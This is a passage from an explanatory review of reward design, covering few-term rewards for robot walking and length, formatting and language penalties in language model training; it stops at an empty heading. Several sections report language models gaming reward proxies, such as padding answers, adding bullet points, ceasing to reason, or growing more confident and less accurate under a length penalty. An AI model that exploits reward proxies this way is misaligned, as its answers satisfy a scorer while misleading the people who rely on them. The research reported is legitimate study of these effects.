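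A drop in slipping and strain during training would be weak evidence on its own, since both may fall simply because the robot is learning to walk. The team therefore also trained policies without the energy term. All of them tapped the ground at high frequency, which could burn out real motors, and one fell off its simulated terrain after four seconds. The energy term clearly prevented much of the behavior that the missing penalties would have discouraged.

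The energy term was not enough by itself. The team had also trained the robot on bumpy ground, in place of explicit rewards for lifting the feet and withstanding pushes. When they kept the energy term but trained on flat ground, all ten runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. They also say that designers can add penalties on ground impacts for rough terrain, because the hardware would otherwise wear out quickly.

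### When energy alone is not enough

A later team at Berkeley found that an energy term could not regulate a robot on its own. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, wanted one policy that would cover all speeds. In their experiments, a fixed energy weight like the one Fu and colleagues used worked only within a narrow range of speeds. They replaced it with a score that depends on energy per unit of movement:

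E = exp(−P ÷ (1000|v| + 500|ω|))

A robot scores 0.82 whether it uses 200 watts to go straight at 1 metre per second or 400 watts to go straight at 2 metres per second. The full reward is (tracking + αE) × exp(−A), where α is the energy weight and A is a sum of auxiliary penalties.

The team added A because the energy score was "insufficient to regularize" the Unitree Go1, another small four-legged robot. They attribute this to the Go1 being light for the strength of its motors. A covers collisions between limbs and ground, joints outside their range, rapid changes in action and the orientation of the body, but it has no terms about gait.

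They then varied α and kept A fixed. With α at 0, the robot bounced on all four feet at every speed. With α at 1, it walked at low speeds, trotted at medium speeds and added a flight phase above about 1.7 metres per second. With α at 1.5, it stopped moving when told to go faster than 1.9 metres per second. So the safety penalties alone did not produce an economical gait, nor did the energy score alone produce acceptable behaviour. The energy score also helped with the task. When told to follow a circle with a 2-metre radius, the robot drifted off it more slowly with α at 1 than at 0, because it made fewer irrelevant movements.

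The two energy papers conflict less than they seem to. Liang and colleagues trained mostly on flat ground, where all ten energy-only runs by Fu and colleagues had also failed. The difference in terrain could explain the result just as well as the Go1's light build, and neither team ran an experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

### Fewer than ten terms

Short rewards now work on humanoids too. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that rewards for humanoid walking often have 20 or more terms, while theirs has fewer than ten. Two terms score how well the robot follows commands for speed and turning. The others cover the height of the swinging foot, deviation from a default pose, feet that cross or point in different directions, not falling, an upright torso and the action rate. The reward has no term for torque,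 energy, foot slip, air time or contact force. With it, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids learned to walk on rough ground and recover from pushes after 15 minutes of training on a single graphics card.

The paper describes the aim as enough structure for robust walking, without enforcing a particular style. Its experiments compare learning algorithms under the short reward but don't test a longer one. They show that a short reward can work, but not whether a torque or slip penalty would have made the robots quieter, cooler or more economical.

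*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the penalties to three, on joint limits, action rate and contact between parts of the robot's own body. It trains a G1 robot to copy recorded human movements. The task reward is the sum of four scores, for the position, orientation, speed and rotation of selected body parts. Each score has the form exp(−e/σ²), where e is the average squared error and σ is a typical error. With one set of weights, the robot learned cartwheels, sprints, spinning jumps, a Charleston, a moonwalk and an elderly person's walk. In simulation, the policies completed all 25 long recordings the team tried, most of them about three minutes long.

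In this case the style is the task. The recording specifies posture, timing and arm swing from moment to moment, so preferences about them need no separate penalty. The recording can also include exceptions that a fixed penalty would discourage, such as an old person's stoop under a penalty for not staying upright, or a moonwalk under a penalty for foot slip.

*OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three penalties and adds a tracking score for objects, for five terms in all. Its G1 carried a chair to a platform, used the chair to climb up, jumped off and rolled on landing. Before training, the system adapts each human movement to the robot's proportions, a step known as retargeting. If a foot in the human recording moves horizontally at less than 1 centimetre per second, the system treats it as planted and requires the robot's foot to stay exactly where it was in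 the previous frame. The system also forbids collisions and movements beyond the joints' range or speed limits, within small numerical errors.

The foot-slip penalty has been replaced by an equation that the data must satisfy. A smoothness penalty has also moved out of the reward and into the retargeting step that produces the data. That step minimizes a weighted sum that includes the change in the robot's pose between frames. The weights encode a preference for smooth movement, but they don't appear in the reward table.

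### Where the missing preferences went

Designers can also influence behaviour outside the reward. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found that the starting positions, the rule for ending an attempt, the form of the actions and the torque limits all strongly affect whether a simulated body learns to move well. The systems that have rewards with few terms use several of these choices to do what penalties do in other systems.

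| Wish | Usual term in the reward | Where the designers put it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Upright body | Body tilt | Fu and colleagues end the attempt if the body pitches by more than 11 degrees or rolls by more than 23 |
| No deep crouch | Body height | Fu and colleagues end the attempt if the body drops below 28 centimetres |
| Lifted feet | Foot clearance | Fu and colleagues train on bumpy ground |
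| Normal stance | Default pose | Fu and colleagues limit commands to within 0.15 or 0.4 radians of the standing pose, depending on the joint |
| Even steps | Gait timing | Seo and colleagues use left-right symmetry to add training data |
| No marching on the spot | Conditions on the air-time bonus | Seo and colleagues set the speed command to zero 20% of the time |
| Soft contacts | Contact force | Liao and colleagues make the joints less stiff |
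| Planted feet | Foot slip | Yang and colleagues hold the foot still in the reference movement |

Several of these choices work like penalties with very large weights. In the energy-only reward, a robot with a target speed of 0.9 metres per second can earn up to 18 points per step, for at most 1,000 steps. If it pitches past 11 degrees halfway through, it forfeits the remaining rewards, up to 9,000 points before discounting. No weight in the reward specifies this loss. The rule doesn't penalise smaller pitch angles, so it keeps the body roughly level without favouring a perfectly level one.

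Termination rules still need tuning. To teach the G1 a backflip off a wall, Yang and colleagues had to let its hands and feet stray up to 0.5 metres from the reference before an attempt ended, compared with 0.25 metres for other movements. They also stopped scoring the orientation of its feet, because the robot's rigid feet can't bend against a wall as human feet do, and close imitation would have interfered with the flip. The real robot then succeeded in all five attempts.

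Not every preference has moved, since some penalties became redundant, as the torque and slip terms did under the energy reward on bumpy ground. Seo and colleagues also kept a default-pose penalty and an upright-torso penalty in the reward. They gradually increased all penalties during training, which is a further design choice that a count of terms doesn't include.

The best evidence that reference movements can substitute for penalty terms comes from experiments that keep the reward fixed and change the references. Yang and colleagues trained policies with identical settings on movements from four retargeting methods. For carrying boxes, the success rate was 82% with their own method and 71%, 51% and 4% with the others. For climbing and crawling over terrain, it was 95% with theirs and between 52% and 79% with the others. In the references from the weaker methods, feet slid and bodies passed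 through objects. Other teams had added penalties on slipping, contact and air time to correct for such flaws.

In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with the reward from *BeyondMimic* and 21 human movements. Policies could follow most of the movements whichever method had prepared the reference data, but flawed references made the robot less robust, particularly in long or fast sequences. The team hypothesizes that enough reward engineering could prevent most of this loss. If so, designers can choose between cleaning the data and adding penalties, and a reward with few terms may reflect careful data preparation rather than fewer demands on the robot.

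Small flaws in the references may not matter. On ordinary movements without objects, Yang and colleagues achieved 100% success both with their own references and with a Unitree set in which the feet skated for 6% of the time they should have been planted. The cleaner references also have flaws. *ReActor* (2026), which retargets movements inside a physics simulation, found faulty ground contacts in the output of both *OmniRetarget* and the method Araújo and colleagues proposed.

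The action-rate penalty has proved hard to remove. Liang and colleagues, Seo and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all include it in their rewards, even where a human recording already supplies a smooth movement to copy. Liao and colleagues call their three remaining penalties critical for making the simulated and real robots behave alike. Once recordings specify how a robot's movement should look, the penalties that remain mostly protect the robot and support sim-to-real transfer, in which a controller trained in simulation runs on a physical robot.

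Some papers still use rewards with many terms. *FORGE* divides its terms into task, locomotion, gait-shaping and regularization rewards. Its gait-shaping terms produce a human-like arm swing. The swing has almost no effect in the simplified model used for the first stage of training, but it gives the second stage a better movement to copy. *TAGA* (2026), a humanoid controller for difficult terrain, adds a learned style reward to hand-written terms for posture, joints, contacts and safety.

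*T-GMP* (2026) also learns its style from recorded movements, which made its results much less sensitive to the other weights, but it still keeps hand-written terms for smoothness and energy use. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) points to a reason for keeping an energy term. A learned style reward measures how closely a movement resembles the recordings, not how hard the robot's motors work to produce it.

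## What do length and style penalties in language model training say?

RLHF usually makes a language model's answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect with Llama-7B models on three collections of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions, Stack contains technical answers with their upvotes, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations. After training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.)

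A length penalty brings training closer to what people want if the reward model overrates length, but if people do want fuller answers, it works against that preference.

### Why reward models came to favour long answers

The usual formula for training a reward model R, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two answers into a probability:

probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

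Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones improves the fit, and length is easy to detect. A rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with 55.7% of the choices in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, compared with 61.5%, 70% and 80% for the trained reward models.

These imbalances are modest, but the reward models relied heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores the model gave to the two answers in each training pair. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even if the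 rater had preferred the shorter one. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have had an outsized effect on training.

Balancing the lengths in the data did not reliably help. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than chance. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62.

The team then checked how much of the reward gain came from length. They sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after RLHF within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

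They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measures nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ L − 1|

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often each version's answers beat those of the model before RLHF.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
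| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| No RLHF, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward reproduced nearly all the gains of RLHF. The language models used as judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the model trained on length won more comparisons with shorter answers. Its answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%.

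Training also magnifies any preference for length in the data. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In a set of conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In a set of summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Yet models trained on these choices wrote answers about twice as long. The raters' choices don't support doubling the length, so a penalty that undoes it mainly corrects a distortion introduced by training.

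It is harder to say how far the correction should go. Singhal and colleagues point out that a longer answer may be more informative, so raters who prefer longer answers are probably responding in part to the content.

### Length bias in 2026

Newer reward models still have length biases, but some are now biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked, on grade-school maths problems, where a solution can become longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias would pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one was verbose.

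None of the five did. An older model, based on the 2020-era language network DeBERTa, picked the correct solution at chance when solutions were of ordinary length, but much more often when the correct one was verbose. Several of the newer models gave verbose correct solutions lower scores, so concise wrong solutions beat them more often. These models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

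The direction of a reward model's length bias can also depend on the text. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of scenarios averaging about 14 words, and all of them favoured the longer one. Each extra token raised a scenario's odds of being preferred by 7–15%. A developer who subtracts points for length without first measuring the bias may therefore penalise length twice, if the reward model already favours shorter text.

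### Charging for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed cost per token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used the formula

R′ = R − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

with λ set to 4 or 8. At λ = 4, an answer that is 50 tokens longer needs 2 more points from the reward model to break even. The penalty shortened answers as intended, though it also changed how confident and accurate they were.

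As with a robot's penalty weights, the size of λ means little unless you know the scale of the other terms. A λ of 4 could impose a severe penalty with one reward model and a mild one with another.

Singhal and colleagues tied the penalty to the spread of the scores instead:

R′ = R + (1 − length ÷ N) × σ

Here N is the intended maximum answer length, and σ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. An answer half as long as N gains 0.5σ, and one twice as long as N loses σ. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 to 72 tokens, but the answers won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT and Stack, training did not converge.

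### Removing length from the score

Fein and colleagues tried to make the reward model ignore length instead. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes the score from that list. They averaged the lists for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise correct solutions, and scaled the difference to length one. The result, p, is the direction in which the numbers move as a solution becomes wordier. They then removed that direction from every new answer:

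h′ = h − (p · h)p

where p · h is the amount of h that lies along p. Suppose an answer had only two numbers, the first of which tracked wordiness. A long answer (3, 2) and a short one (1, 2) would both become (0, 2) and receive the same score.

On a general benchmark for reward models, this reduced the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. For one of the newer models, which had penalized verbosity, the correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305, as the team expected.

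A per-token penalty encodes a preference for short answers, whereas this method is meant to make length irrelevant. It comes closer to what raters want if they care mainly about content, but it can remove useful information if good answers to some questions tend to be long.

### The length term in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. There is no score from which to subtract a penalty, so Park and colleagues worked out where the penalty should go. They started from the usual RLHF objective with a length cost α per token:

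maximize the average of r − α × length − β × KL

where r is the unknown reward behind the raters' choices. The best policy π for this objective has a known form. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp((r − α × length) ÷ β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for r gives

r = β log(π ÷ π_ref) + α × length + a constant for each question

Only the difference between two rewards enters the Bradley–Terry formula, so the constant cancels. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the training loss is

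−log σ(β log(π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l) ÷ π_ref(l)) + α(length of w − length of l))

where σ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Without the last term, this is ordinary DPO.

With the new term, length partly explains the rater's choice. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training, the loss already assigns a 73% probability to that choice, so the pair changes the model relatively little. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the probability is 27%, and the pair has about 2.7 times as much influence.

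The ratio of α to β determines how strongly the best policy favours shorter answers. If α is 0.01, β is 0.1, and raters like two answers equally but one is 10 tokens longer, the training target reduces the longer answer's probability, relative to the shorter one's, to 37% of what it was in the reference model. Park and colleagues found that models trained with the length term wrote answers much closer in length to those of the starting model. Their win rates on each dataset did not differ significantly from those of ordinary DPO, even though GPT-4, which judged the answers, is known to favour longer ones.

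### Shorter reasoning, but only when it is correct

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer. In mathematics, a rule can check the answer without a reward model that might score long responses too highly, but the reasoning still gets longer during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a model called R1-Zero whose responses lengthened steadily during training while its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of the extra reasoning is useful, and a crude length penalty can remove it.

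In the most direct formula, from *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns 0. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, less than a wrong answer. The paper notes that simple mixtures of correctness and length often reduce performance.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, limit how much the penalty can take away:

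reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 as length increases. The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same question, so a long answer to a hard problem is not compared with a short answer to an easy one. With α at 0.2, a correct answer earns 0.90 at average length, 0.85 at one standard deviation longer, and at least 0.80 however long it is. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one as long as α is below 1. Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealized setting where the model can learn any set of probabilities, the best policy under this reward is still always correct.

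In practice, the length penalty slightly reduced accuracy. The model tested had 7 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Before training with the penalty, it needed more than a page to work out 1 + 1. With α at 0.1, its responses on a standard set of maths problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%.

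A routine training step can cancel the effect of a length penalty's weight, α. Many algorithms sample a group of answers to each question, then adjust each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the standard deviation is α ÷ √12. The shortest answer's reward is α ÷ 2 above the average, so its adjusted reward is √3 whatever the value of α. Reducing α from 0.4 to 0.05 would therefore not weaken the pressure for brevity on those questions. When Arora and Zanette included this step, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out.

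### Conditional penalties

Length penalties that start too early can prevent a model from learning to reason. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) reproduced the Kimi k1.5 reasoning model's length penalty, which favours short answers and also penalizes long wrong ones. When they applied it from the start of training on logic puzzles, responses collapsed to very short outputs and accuracy became unstable.

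Their own penalty applies only if three conditions hold. The answer must be correct. It must be more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct answer to the same question. The model's accuracy on the current batch must also be close to the best it has reached so far. On the logic puzzles they set these margins at 200 tokens and 5 percentage points. When accuracy is stable, a correct answer receives an extra

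0.5 if it is within the length margin, or otherwise 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

If the shortest correct answer has 400 tokens and the longest has 1,400, then a 500-token answer gains 0.5, a 900-token answer gains nothing, and the longest loses 0.5. The length term does not apply to wrong answers.

The table gives their results on the puzzles, starting from a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters.

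| Length penalty | Accuracy | Tokens per response, average over training | Tokens per response, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi, added in a second stage | 82% | 1,477 (first stage) | 763 |
| Arora and Zanette | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 93% | 889 | 535 |

On logic puzzles, the average response length during training fell by 40% and accuracy rose by 14 points. On mathematics, Yuan and colleagues tested three training set-ups and cut the average length by 33%, 11% and 21%, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The large accuracy gain may therefore be specific to the logic puzzles. When the team set the length margin to zero on those puzzles, so that every extra token counted, responses became even shorter but accuracy dropped.

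Arora and Zanette's penalty did much worse in these tests than in their own. This may be partly because their model could already reason well, whereas the model in the logic experiment was still learning.

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, penalize length only on questions the model has mastered, meaning that all eight sampled responses are correct. The penalty is zero up to the median length and rises linearly to 1 point for the longest response. That response then scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, but the group contains no wrong answers to benefit from the comparison. Responses became 18.8% shorter with a loss of 0.3 points of accuracy, and 37.5% shorter with a loss of 2.7. The team trained the model only on mathematics, but its responses to questions about code, logic and general knowledge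 also became shorter.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also uses the median length of correct answers as its target, T. A response of length L that exceeds T receives a total penalty of λ(L − T) ÷ T, which the method divides among the reasoning steps, giving the largest shares to those that contributed least progress. This comes closer to penalizing what a reader would call padding than a penalty based on length alone, since two responses of equal length can contain different amounts of padding.

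A length penalty can exempt wrong answers, but training must still count them as failures for brevity to remain a preference among correct answers. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer within 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. When they removed all wrong answers from the training signal, only correct answers remained, some short and some long. The model could then raise its reward just by writing less, and it eventually stopped reasoning.

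### The reader's wish and the developer's

A penalty on tokens serves both readers, who may want short answers because they are easier to use, and developers, who may want them because they cost less to produce. Arora and Zanette mention faster responses and a better user experience, but also carbon emissions and the risk that a company runs its model at a loss. Yuan and colleagues add the cost of training.

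The wish for shorter answers and the wish for less expensive training call for different measures of length. In the logic experiment, applying the Kimi penalty in a second stage cut the final response from 2,632 tokens to 763, an improvement any reader would notice. But responses still averaged 1,477 tokens during the main stage of training, and only the developer pays for those tokens. The reduction from 1,477 to 889 that Yuan and colleagues report therefore saves the developer money, while shorter final responses can benefit both developers and readers.

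People who read only the final answer gain little from a shorter chain of thought except a shorter wait. Li and colleagues penalize the full response, so the model cannot avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the answer. This limits computation and also spares readers an answer full of working. A penalty on the final answer alone would better match what these readers want, but it would not limit the length of the chain of thought.

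The formulas do not closely follow the amount of computation a response uses either. Arora and Zanette note that part of this computation grows with the square of the response's length, but their penalty levels off for very long responses. It also penalizes each token less on questions where the lengths of correct answers vary widely. A developer who cared only about reducing computation would include neither feature, but these features give priority to correctness and allow more effort on hard problems, which both readers and developers would probably want.

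Yuan and colleagues warn that in creative writing and conversation, a length penalty may conflict with the goal or reduce desirable variety in style. These tasks have no clear set of correct answers from which to choose the shortest. Shorter outputs still usefully lower computing costs, but having fewer words doesn't in itself make a story better.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Reward models also respond to an answer's formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and highly ranked reward models all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biased examples gave a reward model a strong format bias even when they made up less than 1% of the training data. A language model can then raise its score by adding bullet points, which is usually easier than improving the content.

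Correcting for format requires a way to measure it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters to measure length and blank lines to measure the number of paragraphs, along with exclamation marks and the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text. It then adjusts a trained reward model's scores without retraining the model. These counts are precise and easy to compute, but they cannot distinguish a helpful numbered list of assembly steps from a list that breaks up an argument.

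Human raters favor lists and bold text, as the reward model does, so a developer who penalizes this formatting does more than correct the reward model to match the raters. The developer has judged that some of the raters' choices shouldn't count, perhaps because people would choose differently if they read more carefully. The penalty then reflects the developer's idea of good writing at least as much as the raters'.

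Other aspects of style are harder to name or count. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model, compared with other models, and whether reward models scored more typical answers higher or lower. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. The researchers expect that removing a single direction, as they did for length, would not work here because the style is entangled with the content.

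Developers can also address length and style through the training data. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model, and kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset. This serves much the same purpose as a length correction, but there is no penalty weight to examine.

### The KL penalty as a preference for the usual manner

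The KL penalty covers everything about a model's style that nobody has listed. As Lamparth and colleagues set out, the best policy for a reward R with KL weight β is

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(R(answer) ÷ β)

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, so their relative probabilities are the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes a plain paragraph three times as often as a list with the same content. If the reward model scores both equally, the trained model will keep that ratio. If the list scores 1 point more and β is 0.5, the list will appear about 2.5 times as often as the paragraph. If β is 2 instead, the paragraph will still be more common.

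The KL penalty therefore works as a default, keeping the reference model's vocabulary, tone and layout unless changing them increases the reward, much as the default-pose penalty keeps a robot near its normal stance. In the length-only experiment by Singhal and colleagues, the model trained on RLCD with a KL penalty won 64% of comparisons. The model trained without one won only 51%, even though its answers were longer. The team suggests that the penalty ruled out repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely have written, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

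A KL penalty favors answers close to the reference model's usual manner, but it does not always shorten them. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL weight, answers on WebGPT shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but on RLCD they grew from 94 to 97. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and distance from the reference model. Their models with a weak KL penalty and a length term wrote answers as short as those from models with a strong KL penalty alone. The models with the length term moved further from the reference model, and their win rates were higher by nearly 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. The strong KL penalty had kept answers short but had also blocked other changes that the judge liked.

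How much of a model's original style survives training also depends on the reference model. DeepSeek set the KL weight for R1-Zero at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400. The penalty could slow changes in style, but after the first replacement it no longer compared the model with the original, only with a version at most 400 steps old.

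### Reasoning in one language

R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between two markers, so that people could find and inspect it. The reward did not penalize mixing languages. The starting model had learned from text in several languages, so even a KL penalty with a fixed reference might not have prevented the mixing.

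For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so a chain with 90% of its words in that language receives 0.9. Subtracting the share of foreign words as a penalty would have the same effect, since the two differ only by a constant. The paper reports that the reward slightly reduced the model's performance, and that DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

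The language term is unusually clear evidence of a preference because the developers accepted it even though it made the model slightly worse at its stated task. The foot-slip penalty is less clear evidence, since it could also be an engineering fix.

DeepSeek added the language reward directly to the other rewards, with a weight of 1. If a correct answer also earns 1 point, raising the share of target-language words from 90% to 100% adds as much reward as a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy. The actual loss of accuracy was slight, but this exchange rate suggests DeepSeek would have accepted a larger one for the sake of readability.

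Smaller models trained to imitate R1 do not show the resulting habit equally in all languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested one such model, with 7 billion parameters, on maths problems in eight languages. The model kept to the language of the question in English and Chinese, but not in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu.

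## What else changes in a language model when length is penalized?

In an invented example, a reward model scores three answers to the same question. It gives 3.0 to a long, accurate answer, 2.0 to a short, hedged one, and 2.2 to a short, confident, wrong one. A developer who wants shorter answers then subtracts 1 point for every 100 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Score after the charge | Share before | Share after |
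|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, accurate | 400 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 55% | 8% |
| Short, hedged | 150 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| Short, confident, wrong | 120 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 25% | 57% |

The last two columns show how often a trained model would give each answer if the KL weight β were 1 and the reference model gave all three equally often. The length penalty cuts the average length from 280 tokens to 152, as the developer wanted, but it also makes the wrong answer the most common one.

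The reward model scored confidence too highly from the start, by 0.2 points. This did less harm while the accurate answer scored higher than both short ones. A length penalty below about 0.29 points per 100 tokens would have kept the accurate answer on top. The hedged answer can't score highest under any length penalty, because it is longer than the wrong answer and scores lower even before the penalty.

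### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar change in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting, with different random seeds.

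As the length penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of free-response general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance level.

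The models trained with RLHF but no length penalty stayed at the starting model's level on all three measures, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that shortening the answers did no harm.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for when correcting one bias in the reward leads training to exploit another. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and reward models already tend to score more confident text higher.

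This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and sounding sure does not by itself make a right answer wrong. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers give the model less text in which to work out a fact before stating it. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, and it used only one small model and one reward model.

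A length penalty does not necessarily change every trait that correlates with length. In the training experiment, the penalty made no statistically significant difference to how often the model changed its answer to agree with the user in a test. Other data had suggested that it might encourage flattery. The team also examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts.

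### How a correction can look perfect

Lamparth and colleagues describe corrections for bias in a common mathematical form. They approximate a reward model's score R as a weighted sum of measurable features:

R = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

The weights g are those that fit best on a fixed set of test answers. To correct for length, the developer subtracts its contribution:

corrected R = R − g₁ × length

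This correction is called a projection because it removes the part of the score that lies along one feature. Suppose the fit gives 0.5 points per 100 tokens and 0.3 points per unit of confidence. After the correction, refitting the same answers gives exactly 0 for length and still 0.3 for confidence. The length penalty in the training experiment has the same form, except that the team chose the coefficient instead of estimating it.

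The test answers stay the same, but training changes which answers the model writes. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be more hedged, a reward for length also holds confidence down. Removing that reward lets confidence rise, even though the weight on confidence has not changed. In the paper's simplest model, the features follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the reward is a weighted sum of them, and

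change in average confidence = −ρ × a ÷ β

where a is the length weight that the correction removes and ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. If a and β are both 1 and ρ is −0.3, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The same formula gives the change in quality if ρ is replaced by the correlation between length and quality. If the starting model's longer answers are better, removing the reward for length makes the average answer worse.

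The paper classifies corrections by what happens to true quality and to the other unwanted features once the model has been optimized.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

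The training experiment belongs in the bottom right cell. Another label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies to corrections that change cells when the developer fits them on different test answers.

These classes treat length as having no value in itself. A developer who thinks readers want brevity would value some of the 34 tokens saved and might accept a small loss of accuracy in return. The penalty weight shows how much reward-model score the developer would give up for a shorter answer, but not that the developer would accept a 15-point loss of accuracy or that anyone wanted a more confident model.

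### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

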